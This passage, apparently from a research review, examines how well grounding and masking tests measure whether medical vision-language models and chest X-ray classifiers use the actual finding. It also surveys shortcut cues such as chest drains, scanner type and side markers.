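Each model that trained on only one of the two datasets has a much higher mAP50 on that dataset. MAIRA-2 is the best of the four on PadChest-GR and by far the worst on VinDr-CXR, so the gap can't come simply from one dataset being harder. This supports the idea that models learn the conventions of particular radiologists, such as how far a box extends beyond the visible abnormality.

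The other results weaken that idea. RadVLM was trained on both datasets, yet its mAP50 on PadChest-GR is half its score on VinDr-CXR. Both K2Sight models beat it on PadChest-GR even though they weren't trained on that dataset. MAIRA-2's advantage on PadChest-GR nearly disappears when measured with RoDeO. Part of the reason may be that a strict threshold like 50% turns a small difference in how tightly people draw boxes into a large difference in score.

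Li and colleagues also tested their models on the 644 PadChest-GR pairs with abnormality types that VinDr-CXR lacks. mAP50 fell from 11.7% on familiar types to 3.0% on unfamiliar ones for K2Sight-Light, and from 13.1% to 8.5% for K2Sight-Base. Both sets come from the same hospital and were marked by the same procedure, so the decline comes from the difference in abnormality types. The RoDeO results are again less consistent, because K2Sight-Base scored higher on the unfamiliar types (46.2%) than on the familiar ones.

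Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, state more generally that detectors trained on the few available boxes transfer poorly to other hospitals. They take the location from the report instead of training on boxes around abnormalities, and teach an image-generating model to connect phrases such as "left lung" with the usual position of that region. They report that this method also works well on VinDr-CXR, but that dataset has no report phrases to match with its boxes, so they had to write artificial ones. Moving between these datasets therefore changes the text as well as the images and the boxes.

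These scores show that a result measured against one group's boxes may not carry over to another group's. The fine-tuning experiment with shuffled boxes made clear that none of the scores shows what a model uses to answer a question.

### Image use was more stable

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swap test on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, and every system stayed in the same group. The four image-using systems changed between 49.6% (Qwen3-VL-32B) and 68.6% (RAD-DINO) of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. Their premiums ranged from 26.3 to 51.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the original questions. LLaVA-Med-7B again changed none of its correct answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 8.7%, and its premium of 0.8 points was indistinguishable from zero.

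The systems also ranked almost identically by balanced accuracy on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.976. Three limitations make this agreement a little less impressive. The two text-only controls could not have left their group. The researchers fitted RAD-DINO's classifiers for this test on other CheXpert images, so it could have learned Stanford's conventions. The groups are also coarse, since a system whose premium fell from 30 points to 5 would still count as using the image if the interval excluded zero.

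CheXpert is also a fairly easy second dataset after MIMIC-CXR, because it comes from another American hospital and its labels cover the same 14 categories. VinDr-CXR and PadChest differ much more, including in who decides that a finding is present.

The two results don't conflict, mainly because they measure different things. The CheXpert test replaced whole radiographs and hid no marked regions. Suppose fluid inside the box adds 0.6 to a model's margin for Yes, and a drain and other signs elsewhere add 1.4. Replacing the radiograph with one from a healthy patient removes all 2.0, while hiding the box removes 0.6. If the radiologists at another hospital draw boxes that cover only half of the fluid, hiding the box removes perhaps 0.3, but replacing the radiograph still removes 2.0. The measured dependence on the marked region halves even though the model's use of the image hasn't changed.

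RAD-DINO already showed this pattern within one family of datasets. It had the highest premium in the swap test but, among the systems that use the image, the lowest in the masking test. Passing the swap test on a second hospital's films is therefore good evidence that a model still uses the image there, but weak evidence that it uses the finding.

### A change that doesn't involve the boxes

The results for MedGemma's heatmaps also differed between the two datasets that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for CheXagent. The correlation between a patch's attention and its measured effect on the answer was slightly negative on PadChest and slightly positive (0.053 to 0.061) on VinDr-CXR.

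These correlations are all weak, but calculating them doesn't require a radiologist's box, so differences in how tightly people draw boxes can't explain why the correlation changed. Unless the change is noise, something about the films, the findings or the questions must explain it. The same factors could have affected CheXagent's PadChest result, so it would be premature to blame that result on the boxes alone.

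### Marking the same images in two styles

To separate these explanations, two groups of radiologists could mark the same films, drawn from both datasets. One group would follow the VinDr-CXR procedure and box whatever they can see, without a report. The other would follow the PadChest-GR procedure and box the findings named in a report. The test would include only findings that both groups agree are present. The researchers would then ask CheXagent the same questions in the same words and compare each box with control regions of equal size that don't overlap the finding.

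This gives four average effects, one for each combination of films and marking style. The patterns would have different explanations:

| Where the effect is large | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With VinDr-style boxes, on both sets of films | The boxes differ in how well they cover the evidence, and CheXagent uses the finding on both sets |
| On VinDr-CXR films, with both styles of box | CheXagent uses the finding more on these films, because of its training, the image quality or the mix of findings |
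| Only with VinDr-style boxes on VinDr-CXR films | CheXagent has learned something specific to this combination, which is closest to what Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest |
| In all four combinations | Wording, label errors or the choice of control regions produced the original gap |

To interpret the second pattern, the researchers would also have to balance the findings across the two sets of films. If a gap remained, they could take a model trained on neither dataset, fine-tune two copies, only one with VinDr-CXR's boxes, and repeat the test. A larger effect in the copy trained with the boxes would show that they had changed what the model depends on.

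A partial version needs no new annotation, because more than one radiologist independently marked some of the images in both datasets. Hiding each radiologist's box in turn would show how much the effect varies when only the annotator changes. Enlarging and shrinking every box by a fixed proportion would show how much the effect depends on how tightly the boxes are drawn. If these changes moved the effect by only a few hundredths, box style could hardly explain a gap of 0.53.

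### The same experiment with written reports

For written reports, researchers have already done the equivalent of marking the same image in two styles. Developers usually score a model's report by comparing it with a radiologist's, so a difference in writing habits can look like a clinical error. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model's report fixed and used a language model, OpenAI's o3, to rewrite each radiologist's report in up to 12 ways. For example, one version left out most of the normal findings, and another replaced terms with synonyms. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and found a difference that could change the patient's treatment in only six.

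The scores often changed anyway. In one example, CheXagent missed a small scar-like nodule (a granuloma) but correctly reported that the pleura, the lining around the lungs, was otherwise normal. Its report scored 0.833 against the original reference on GREEN, a metric from 0 to 1 for which a language model matches the findings in two reports. The rewritten reference had the same clinical content but summarized the normal findings in more general terms. The language model no longer matched them to CheXagent's, and the same report's score fell to 0.

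That is a single report, but the effect was large enough to change how models ranked. Jeong and colleagues compared nine models on four datasets. On MIMIC-CXR with the original references, the model Libra scored significantly better than CheXOne on RadCliQ-v1, a widely used combined score. When the references were rewritten in each of the 12 ways, Libra remained significantly better in only two cases, the models tied in four, and CheXOne was significantly better in six.

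Some models score higher with a particular style of reference report because they write that way themselves. When the rewritten references merged separate comments on the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) into one about the "cardiomediastinal" outline, MedVersa's score rose and MedGemma-4B's fell. MedVersa used that word in 59.6% of its reports on this dataset, and MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%.

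The size of the problem depends on the metric. CRIMSON, which excludes normal findings by design, was the most stable of the five main scores that Jeong and colleagues examined. The tests cover only the findings section of each report, which exaggerates the effect of moving a sentence to another section. For comparisons between models, Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring against several clinically equivalent references and reporting how much the ranking changes. For a model intended for one hospital, they recommend references in that hospital's own style, because following local conventions may be part of what makes a report good.

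## Could the gray or blurred patch itself cause the effect?

Hiding part of a radiograph means replacing it with something else, and the model may react to the replacement as well as to the missing finding. When Sadanandan and Behzadan grayed out the marked region on VinDr-CXR films, CheXagent's margin fell by 0.568 more than when they grayed out a random region. Some of that difference could come from the gray patch itself rather than the loss of the finding.

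Every shade on a radiograph has a medical meaning. Air lets X-rays through and looks black, while fluid, soft tissue and bone absorb more and look lighter. A gray rectangle over dark lung can therefore look like an opacity, and a black one can look like air, as in a pneumothorax. Blur can also mislead because it erases the fine lines of the lung's blood vessels, and missing vessel lines are one sign of a pneumothorax. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in photographs, where black pixels may belong to a car and gray ones to a house, so no fixed color reliably represents missing content.

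A rectangle is also unlike anything in most training images. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers toward unrelated classes and made them worse at using the parts still visible. A model reading a chest film might therefore change its answer even when enough evidence remains outside the rectangle.

### How the patch can inflate the result

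Suppose the correct answer is Yes. A fill can lower the margin for Yes by removing evidence (e) and raise it by looking like the disease (a). The two margins are then

m_marked = m_original − e_marked + a_marked

m_control = m_original − e_control + a_control

and the measured effect is

m_control − m_marked = (e_marked − e_control) + (a_control − a_marked).

The first bracket is what the test should measure. The second is bias, which is zero only if the fill looks equally like disease in both places. A gray fill is unlikely to meet this condition, because a gray rectangle stands out on clear lung but adds little to an area that is already white.

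For example, a model might ignore a real opacity and answer Yes with a margin of 1.0. Graying out the opacity leaves the margin at 1.0. Graying out clear lung creates what looks like an opacity and raises the margin to 1.4. The measured effect is 0.4, even though hiding the real opacity changed nothing. Reporting the two margins separately would reveal this error, because the control margin would be higher than the original.

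A gray patch can also make the measured effect too small. If the gray rectangle over the finding still looks like an opacity, the margin stays high even though the real evidence is covered.

The bias from a black patch depends on the finding. Covering a white opacity with black makes the area look much more like air-filled lung, so it may lower the margin by more than the loss of evidence alone would. A pneumothorax is already dark, so a black patch may leave the sign almost intact.

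*CheXthought* (2026) blacked out the relevant anatomical region on CheXpert films and counted how often a model still reported the finding. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in 41.6% of pneumothorax cases, 75% of effusion cases and none of the enlarged-heart cases. The black fill may explain some of the pneumothorax reports, because air also looks dark on an X-ray. It can hardly explain the effusion reports, because fluid looks white. Those answers probably came from other signs in the film or from a tendency to report effusions.

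The heart result is hard to interpret because blacking out the heart removes the organ to be measured but also makes the film look very strange. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B kept 97% of its correct answers about enlarged hearts when the radiologist's box was blacked out. The two tests used different models and hid different areas, so either difference could explain the contrast.

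### What the blur check rules out

Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the VinDr-CXR test using blur instead of gray. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, so a patch of clear lung stays dark rather than looking like an opacity. The effect rose from 0.568 to 0.692, whereas it should have dropped to about zero if the gray control patches had produced all of it. They conclude that this rules out an artifact from gray patches that look like opacities. It does rule that out as the main explanation on VinDr-CXR, but gray may still have changed the size of the effect.

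The rise itself is less certain, because they give no confidence interval for either number. On PadChest, the interval extended about 0.06 to each side. If they used all 637 boxed PadChest questions and all 300 from VinDr-CXR, and the effect varied as much from question to question in both datasets, the VinDr-CXR intervals would extend about 0.09 to each side. Both effects would then be far from zero, but the 0.124 difference between them could be partly noise.

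If the rise is real, it is probably because gray patches over the findings still looked somewhat like opacities, which kept the margin from falling as much. The same may have happened on PadChest, where Sadanandan and Behzadan report only one result and evidently used gray. But a bias of about 0.12 is much too small to explain the 0.53 gap between the two datasets.

The check doesn't rule out an effect of position. The control region was random, so it could land on a shoulder, the abdomen or the background, where a change matters little for questions about the lungs. The radiologist's box nearly always lies over the lungs or the heart. A model that became less certain after any change to the middle of the chest would show a positive effect with both gray and blur.

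The patch's unfamiliar texture could also contribute. A smooth rectangle stands out more in some parts of a detailed film than in others. Blurring the lung erases its vessels, but blurring the abdomen changes very little because it is already fairly smooth. The control edit may therefore be milder than the edit to the marked region, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

Large findings, finally, survive blurring. If a round white spot has radius r and the blur is Gaussian with width σ, the share of the spot's contrast that remains at its center is

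1 − exp(−r² / (2σ²)).

A blur with a width of 10 pixels reduces a nodule with a radius of 5 pixels to 12% of its original contrast, while a white area with a radius of 40 pixels keeps nearly all of its contrast. A large effusion would therefore stay white, but with softer edges. If blurring lowered CheXagent's margin as much for large effusions as for small nodules, that would suggest the model was reacting to something other than the loss of the finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan report neither the strength of the blur nor the effect by size of finding, so their result can't show whether the blur itself lowered the margin.

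### Moving the control rectangle into the chest

Lotfinia and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving their control rectangle. In their main test, they blacked out a far corner of the image, which may show only a shoulder or background, so hiding it could be too mild a disturbance. Their stricter control usually (in 322 of the 452 cases) hid the area that mirrors the box in the other half of the chest.

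The table shows the grounding specificity premium in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the stricter control. The premium is the share of correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden, minus the share that changed when the control region was hidden.

| System | Premium, corner control | Premium, matched position |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 27.9 | 18.2 (13.5 to 23.7) |
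| Gemma-4-26B | 27.0 | 19.8 (15.1 to 24.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.7 | 4.0 (0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAD-DINO with classifiers | 5.3 | 3.5 (1.4 to 5.7) |

The premium fell by 1.9 to 9.7 points but stayed positive for every system that used the images. A general sensitivity to black rectangles in the chest therefore can't explain the whole effect, although the interval for Qwen3-VL-32B barely excludes zero.

The premium could have fallen because a black rectangle is more disruptive in the chest than in a corner, or because the mirrored rectangle covered real evidence. The second can happen when a finding affects both lungs, as Lotfinia and colleagues note, and edema usually affects both. The three multimodal image-using systems kept 72.7 to 88.1% of their correct edema answers when the corner was hidden, but only 42.4 to 66.7% when the matched position was hidden.

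The mirrored rectangles also changed more answers than the 119 rectangles that the researchers had moved to avoid overlapping the box, which again suggests that lost evidence matters. This comparison is rough because many of those 119 cases are probably enlarged hearts, whose boxes cross the midline.

Reader A, the only radiologist who saw films with the matched position hidden, changed 9.3% of the correct answers on those films, compared with 4.7% when the corner was hidden. A radiologist is unlikely to mistake a black rectangle for air in the chest, so the increase plausibly came from lost evidence. The stricter matched-position control therefore probably makes the premium too low for findings on both sides of the chest, while the corner control may make it too high.

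The patch was black at both control positions, so this test addresses the patch's position but not its appearance. The CheXagent test compared two fills but placed the control patch at random. Using both fills at matched positions on the same films would separate the effect of position from the effect of fill.

### Comparing the fills

*IBO* (2024) compares ways of hiding parts of microscope images of tissue. If I is the image, M is 1 inside the hidden region and 0 outside, and I ∗ G is the blurred image, then

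black: I′ = I(1 − M)

blur: I′ = I(1 − M) + (I ∗ G)M.

Another option is to fill the region with random pixel values from the image's own brightness range. *IBO* rates this as more realistic than blacking out or blurring the region, though it can still leave artifacts. *IBO* itself uses inpainting, which generates plausible content for the hidden region.

The table compares the main options for a chest radiograph. Most of the risks follow from how diseases look on the film, and few have been measured directly.

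| Fill | What it removes | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Everything in the region | A hard-edged area that looks like air | Imitates a pneumothorax, or exaggerates the loss of a white finding |
| Gray | Everything in the region | A hard-edged area that looks like soft tissue or fluid | Imitates an opacity, either on clear lung or where the finding was |
| Image mean | Everything in the region | A flat area with the film's average brightness | As with gray, but the shade and the bias vary between films |
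| Blur | Fine detail and small findings | A smooth area of similar brightness | Leaves large findings visible and erases lung vessels |
| Inpainting | Everything in the region | Content that fits the surroundings | Continues disease from outside the box, or erases normal structures |
| Synthetic removal of the finding | Ideally only the finding | A healthy appearance | Removes other cues too, or leaves part of the finding |

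The edges of the altered region can also affect the result. In its blur tests on general-purpose models, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) enlarges each region by 4 pixels to avoid artifacts from a sharp boundary. On a chest film, a straight edge might resemble a tube or the edge of a collapsed lung.

A flat fill can affect how software handles the surrounding anatomy. In heart CT scans, *Small metal artifact detection and inpainting in cardiac CT images* (2024) used a single value to replace areas that metal had distorted, and a program that outlines the parts of the heart still had trouble finding their borders. When the areas were inpainted instead, its outlines looked nearly identical to those on the undistorted scans. The comparison was by eye, and the program was not a vision-language model.

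The choice of fill made little difference in one test on chest radiographs. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* introduces CLEAR, a program that alters part of an image to estimate whether a phrase in a model's report has visual support. For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR ranked an unsupported phrase as riskier than a supported one about 80% of the time, whether it used blur, a mask, the mean or noise. The largest difference was between 75.7% with blur and 78.4% with the mean, for LLaVA-Med's reports on another collection.

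This is only weak evidence that the fill doesn't affect a model's answers. CLEAR combines many measurements and ranks each one against others made with the same model and dataset. If gray lowered every margin equally, the ranks would stay the same, although some of the model's answers might change.

Many image encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and turn each into a token. With these encoders, researchers can drop the tokens of the patches they want to hide instead of filling those patches with gray or blur. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* did this and substantially reduced the bias in its classifiers. In a medical vision-language model, researchers would have to drop the tokens before the encoder mixes information between patches, because the remaining tokens could otherwise still carry information about the finding. An incomplete set of tokens may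 also be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

### Removing only the finding

For the patient with an effusion and a drainage catheter, the ideal edit would remove the fluid and restore the sharp angle above the diaphragm, but leave the catheter and everything else unchanged. The correct answer would then be No, and the image would contain no rectangle that could affect the model's answer. If the model still answered Yes, it might be relying on the catheter. An image swap or a black box would not separate the effect of the fluid from that of the catheter as cleanly.

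Lotfinia and colleagues consider such edited radiographs a more faithful test than their black rectangles and point to RadEdit, an image editor for medical scans. Xiong and colleagues already used an image editor this way in their MedFocus study to select cases where the marked region affected the answer.

*Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (2018) trained three networks on patches of normal radiographs to replace abnormalities with normal-looking tissue. A human expert found the small edited patches hard to detect. The study left larger regions for future work, but removing a large effusion or an enlarged heart requires editing such regions. To shrink a heart, the editor must also generate the lung behind it. A network may also respond to traces of editing that a person can't see.

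An edit can change the model's answer even when the finding is still there. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with a control edit to a ring at the lesion site, which should leave the lesion visible. One editing method was Telea inpainting, a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. After this edit, the model reported no lesion in 12 of 17 chest radiographs, compared with 2 of 34 colonoscopy images and none of the 33 breast ultrasounds or 24 brain MRI scans.

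Seventeen films is a very small sample. Lesions on radiographs also often have faint borders, so the ring edit may have removed part of some lesions. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have caused the problem, since the gap between ring edits and edits far from the lesion was about the same before and after fine-tuning. Without the ring control, one would have assumed that the model changed its answer because the lesion was gone.

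The same algorithm caused no such problem in *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), which used it on questions about diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina. Inpainting the relevant region still lowered the margin of a model trained with black fills, while inpainting another region of the same shape and size had almost no effect (−0.033). The 381 questions came from only 23 groups of images, so they provide less independent evidence than 381 unrelated questions would. The difference between the two studies is a reason to test an editing method on chest radiographs before relying on it there.

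Synthetic removal can make a model seem to rely on the fluid more or less than it does. An image editor trained on films where drains accompany effusions may erase the drain along with the fluid. A model that relies on the drain would then switch to No and appear to use the fluid. If the editor instead leaves a little fluid behind, a model that correctly still answers Yes would appear to ignore the fluid.

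A sham edit would help control for traces of the editing. The editor would redraw the same region but keep the effusion, and the researcher would compare the model's margins on this film and the one with the effusion removed. Both films would contain similar traces, so their effects would largely cancel out. Radiologists would still have to confirm that only the sham-edited film shows the effusion and that both films show the catheter. An automatic classifier is a poor substitute because it may itself use the catheter to detect the effusion.

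## Which unintended cues inside the image do models pick up?

A model that uses the radiograph can still rely on the wrong part of it, such as the drainage catheter of a patient with an effusion. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label but is not evidence of the disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies image swaps to pneumothorax questions, but these swaps can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut or on the finding itself.

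Most research on shortcuts concerns image classifiers, which take only an image and output a score for each finding. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

### Hospitals, side markers and drains

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems to test how well pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals they were not trained on. Performance varied, partly because a classifier can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

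Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 films, and pneumonia is present in 30% of the first hospital's films and 2% of the second's. A classifier that recognizes only the hospital, and scores the first hospital's films higher, has an AUC of 0.76 on all the films together but 0.5 within either hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, similarly found that recent COVID-19 classifiers seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals because they relied on confounding cues. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists these cues as side markers (the letters that show left or right), text annotations and image borders. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers collected the training images. If the films with and without COVID-19 come from different sources, any difference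 in lettering or cropping separates the two groups.

They also warn that testing on outside data isn't enough to show that a model relies on signs of the disease. Lettering may differ between hospitals, but chest drains accompany pneumothorax almost everywhere because doctors use them to remove the air. A classifier that relies on drains could therefore pass a test at another hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

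That gap suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. However, a drain that has worked leaves little air to detect.

### What a classifier can do without the lungs

Another way to find shortcuts, without guessing what they are, is to remove the part of the image that matters. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 PadChest films. They removed the lungs either along their outline or with a larger rectangular box. They trained separate classifiers on full films, films with the lungs removed, and films with only the lungs, then tested each classifier on every version.

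Pneumonia affects the lung tissue, so a classifier that relies on the disease should have an AUC of about 0.5 when the lungs are removed from the image. A higher AUC means the classifier has learned to use something else in the image that predicts the label. With the whole box removed in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.72, so those facts alone don't account for the result.

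This reasoning works only if the removed region contained all the evidence. Removing the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, so a classifier can still legitimately detect an enlarged heart. Part of an effusion may also remain. The outline shows the shape of the lungs, which is why Sourget and colleagues also used the box.

A radiology resident with five years of experience read some of the films to check for leftover evidence of disease. The films without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The classifiers had been trained on thousands of such films and the resident had not, but the result still makes it unlikely that the classifiers relied mainly on ordinary signs of disease.

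A classifier trained on films without lungs shows that the shortcut exists, but not that a classifier trained on full films uses it. For all five conditions, the full-film classifier did better on films without lungs than on films with only the lungs. This comparison is weaker evidence of shortcut use than it seems, because a pair of lungs on a black background looks very unlike a normal film. The classifier's internal representation of the full film was also more similar to that of the film without lungs (0.90, where 1 means identical direction) than to that of the lungs alone (0.76). Still, a classifier that can get the label from outside the lungs could use that shortcut when the lungs are visible too.

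Sourget and colleagues identified only some of the cues. When the classifier detected an enlarged heart, a heatmap made by hiding parts of the image highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. In films without lungs, the heatmap often highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason.

Cues specific to one hospital should stop working elsewhere. On full films from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the classifiers trained on images without the lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. But those trained on only the lungs did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67, so poor transfer doesn't show which classifiers relied on shortcuts.

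A classifier can also pass the removal test and still use a shortcut, because the shortcut can be inside the region that contains the real evidence. In photographs of the retina, the signs of glaucoma are in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Without the disc, classifiers performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44. Sourget and colleagues then took a classifier trained on only the disc and slightly enlarged the visible area, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0, even though the disc's size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at the proportions within it.

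### When one disease raises the score for another

A classifier can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. Very sick patients often have several findings, so the classifier may learn that one abnormality makes every other label more likely. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a single finding to a normal film and checking whether the scores for other findings changed.

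RoentMod combines an existing generator of chest radiographs with a general image-editing method. It adds noise to an encoded version of the film, then removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Because the noise destroys only part of the original information, the new film mostly keeps the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited films and judged about 93% realistic. For six findings, the requested abnormality was present in 89 to 99% of cases. Cooke and colleagues dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which were less reliable.

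They tested four models that output a score for each finding: two versions of TorchXRayVision, and the chest X-ray foundation models ElixrB and Ark+. To compare models, they converted each score to a percentile among that model's scores for the whole collection. If adding an effusion moves a film's hernia score from the 30th to the 70th percentile, the change is 40 points.

Adding one finding to an image changed all four models' scores for other findings. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points when other findings were added. The TorchXRayVision model trained on several collections reacted strongly to masses, effusions, enlarged hearts and edema. The version trained on a single collection reacted less.

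Not all of this is shortcut learning, because RoentMod often added more than the prompt requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the films edited to show edema and in 35 to 50% of those edited to show other findings. Cooke and colleagues discarded films only if the unintended finding was outside the eight they studied, so films with an unrequested enlarged heart stayed in. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been correct.

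Some findings also occur together for medical reasons. Pneumonia can cause an effusion, so a model's pneumonia score should rise somewhat when it detects one. That doesn't explain why hernia scores also rose. But percentiles can exaggerate the change. If nearly all films have a tiny hernia score, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% could move a film above most of the collection without affecting any diagnosis.

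Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the editing may also have changed the scores. They compared each edited film only with the untouched original, without a sham edit as a control.

They then trained a new classifier on 65,315 real films and 136,000 synthetic ones. In the same test, most of the unwanted changes disappeared, but the classifier still overestimated pneumonia when a mass was present and an enlarged heart when edema was present. It also developed a new tendency to underestimate a finding when another was present, because each edited film had been given only one finding. That would be a problem for a patient with both pneumonia and an effusion.

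Because the same editor made the training and test images, the classifier may partly have learned to ignore traces of editing. Its results on real films are better evidence. For five of the six findings, its AUC on PadChest was 0.01 to 0.11 higher than that of the TorchXRayVision model trained on real films from the same NIH collection. For masses, it was slightly lower.

### Do vision-language models use the drain?

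The clearest evidence on drains in vision-language models comes from CLIP-style models, which convert an image and a phrase into lists of numbers and measure how similar the two are, rather than writing answers. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* by comparing each X-ray with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings". They treated an X-ray as more likely to show a pneumothorax the closer it was to the first phrase.

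They compared films with and without drains using an adjusted version of the AUPRC, a measure of how many of a model's alarms are correct as it catches more of the true cases:

adjusted score = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(p),

where p is the share of films with the finding. Random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Five of the six models scored higher on films with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The paper's abstract states that all six did, but its results section makes an exception for CXR-CLIP. That model had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR, so it probably had little ability to lose.

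Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, to find where in the network such shortcuts arise. They froze its image encoder and attached 17 linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict the diagnosis from the output of one stage of the network. An earlier study with artificial cues had found that noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, while a small colored square affected the later ones. A drain should therefore affect the later layers, as the square did, and differences between scanners should affect the early layers, as the noise did.

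For pneumothorax on the NIH films, the probes' confidence stayed low until the 13th stage and then rose, especially when the finding was present. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a drain shortcut. But the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung is small and local, as a drain is, so a probe that used the disease itself might show the same late rise. Confidence here means distance from a probability of 50%, so it doesn't show whether a drain pushed the prediction toward Yes or No.

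The final probe's AUC was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier classifier. This test also divided the films without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. If the drain labels were right, drains couldn't help distinguish films with a pneumothorax from films without one in either group, so even a probe that relied heavily on drains might show little gap.

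The drain labels were often wrong, though. For films without a pneumothorax, they came from an automatic detector, which found drains in a surprisingly high 46% of the test films. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that the detector had missed a visible drain in three.

Their PadChest results contain a stronger sign of a shortcut. Of the 82 test films with a pneumothorax, 78 came from Philips scanners, compared with about half of the films without one. Predicting pneumothorax from the scanner's manufacturer alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The final probe had an AUC of 0.875 on all films, but 0.801 on the Philips films and 0.852 on those from the other manufacturer.

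The combined AUC could exceed both of the others by that much only if the probe did especially well when the two films came from different scanners. The published numbers imply that it ranked a Philips film with a pneumothorax above the other manufacturer's film without one at least 94% of the time. When both films came from Philips, it ranked the one with a pneumothorax higher 80% of the time. This gap would be expected if the probe used the scanner as a cue, although the other machine's patients may have been healthier and easier to classify. The other manufacturer's films also carry an "R" marker, so Pedersen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cue was the marker or the scanner's noise.

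The same scanners made little difference for an enlarged heart, with AUCs of 0.917 and 0.893, and the confidence curves did not look like those of a shortcut. Enlarged hearts were about equally common in images from both scanners, so knowing the scanner barely helped predict the label.

Probes can show what information an encoder contains, but not whether a model uses it. Sourget and colleagues could predict a patient's sex from the image representations of all six CLIP-style models with an AUC of at least 0.86, but they caution that this doesn't show the models use sex to diagnose disease. Shortcut detection methods can also raise false alarms. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to several encoders, including RAD-DINO, which was also in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. Three of the methods always reported a shortcut, even in artificial data that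 had none. Of the other ten, three to five detected information about sex in the CheXpert representations.

None of these studies shows whether a drain in the image causes a text-generating model to answer Yes when asked about pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues list such models as a subject for further work. A synthetic edit that removed the drain but left the pneumothorax would test this directly.

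### Marks drawn on the image

Researchers have also tested how marks added to an image affect models that write answers. A mark reveals the label if its presence predicts the answer, as when circles appear only around tumours. If a mark, such as an arrow, appears equally often with and without the finding, it only directs attention to part of the image.

*Med-R²* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on CT and MRI images with a red mark, asking whether there was a lesion inside it. In the helpful version of the question, the mark surrounds a lesion. In the misleading version, judging from the published example, it surrounds an area without one. The benchmark contains equal numbers of both, so the presence of a mark doesn't predict the correct answer.

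The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The last column is the mean of the other two, which equals balanced accuracy if the misleading marks never contain a lesion.

| Model | Helpful mark | Misleading mark | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-14B | 96.1 | 65.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 88.4 | 27.1 | 57.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B | 87.5 | 21.5 | 54.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 90.7 | 12.4 | 51.6 |
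| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.2 | 22.9 | 34.1 |

Eleven of the 14 models were wrong more often than right when the mark was misleading. Overall, Janus-Pro-7B did barely better than a model that always answers Yes. MedGemma-4B did worse than such a model, so a habit of answering Yes can't be its only problem.

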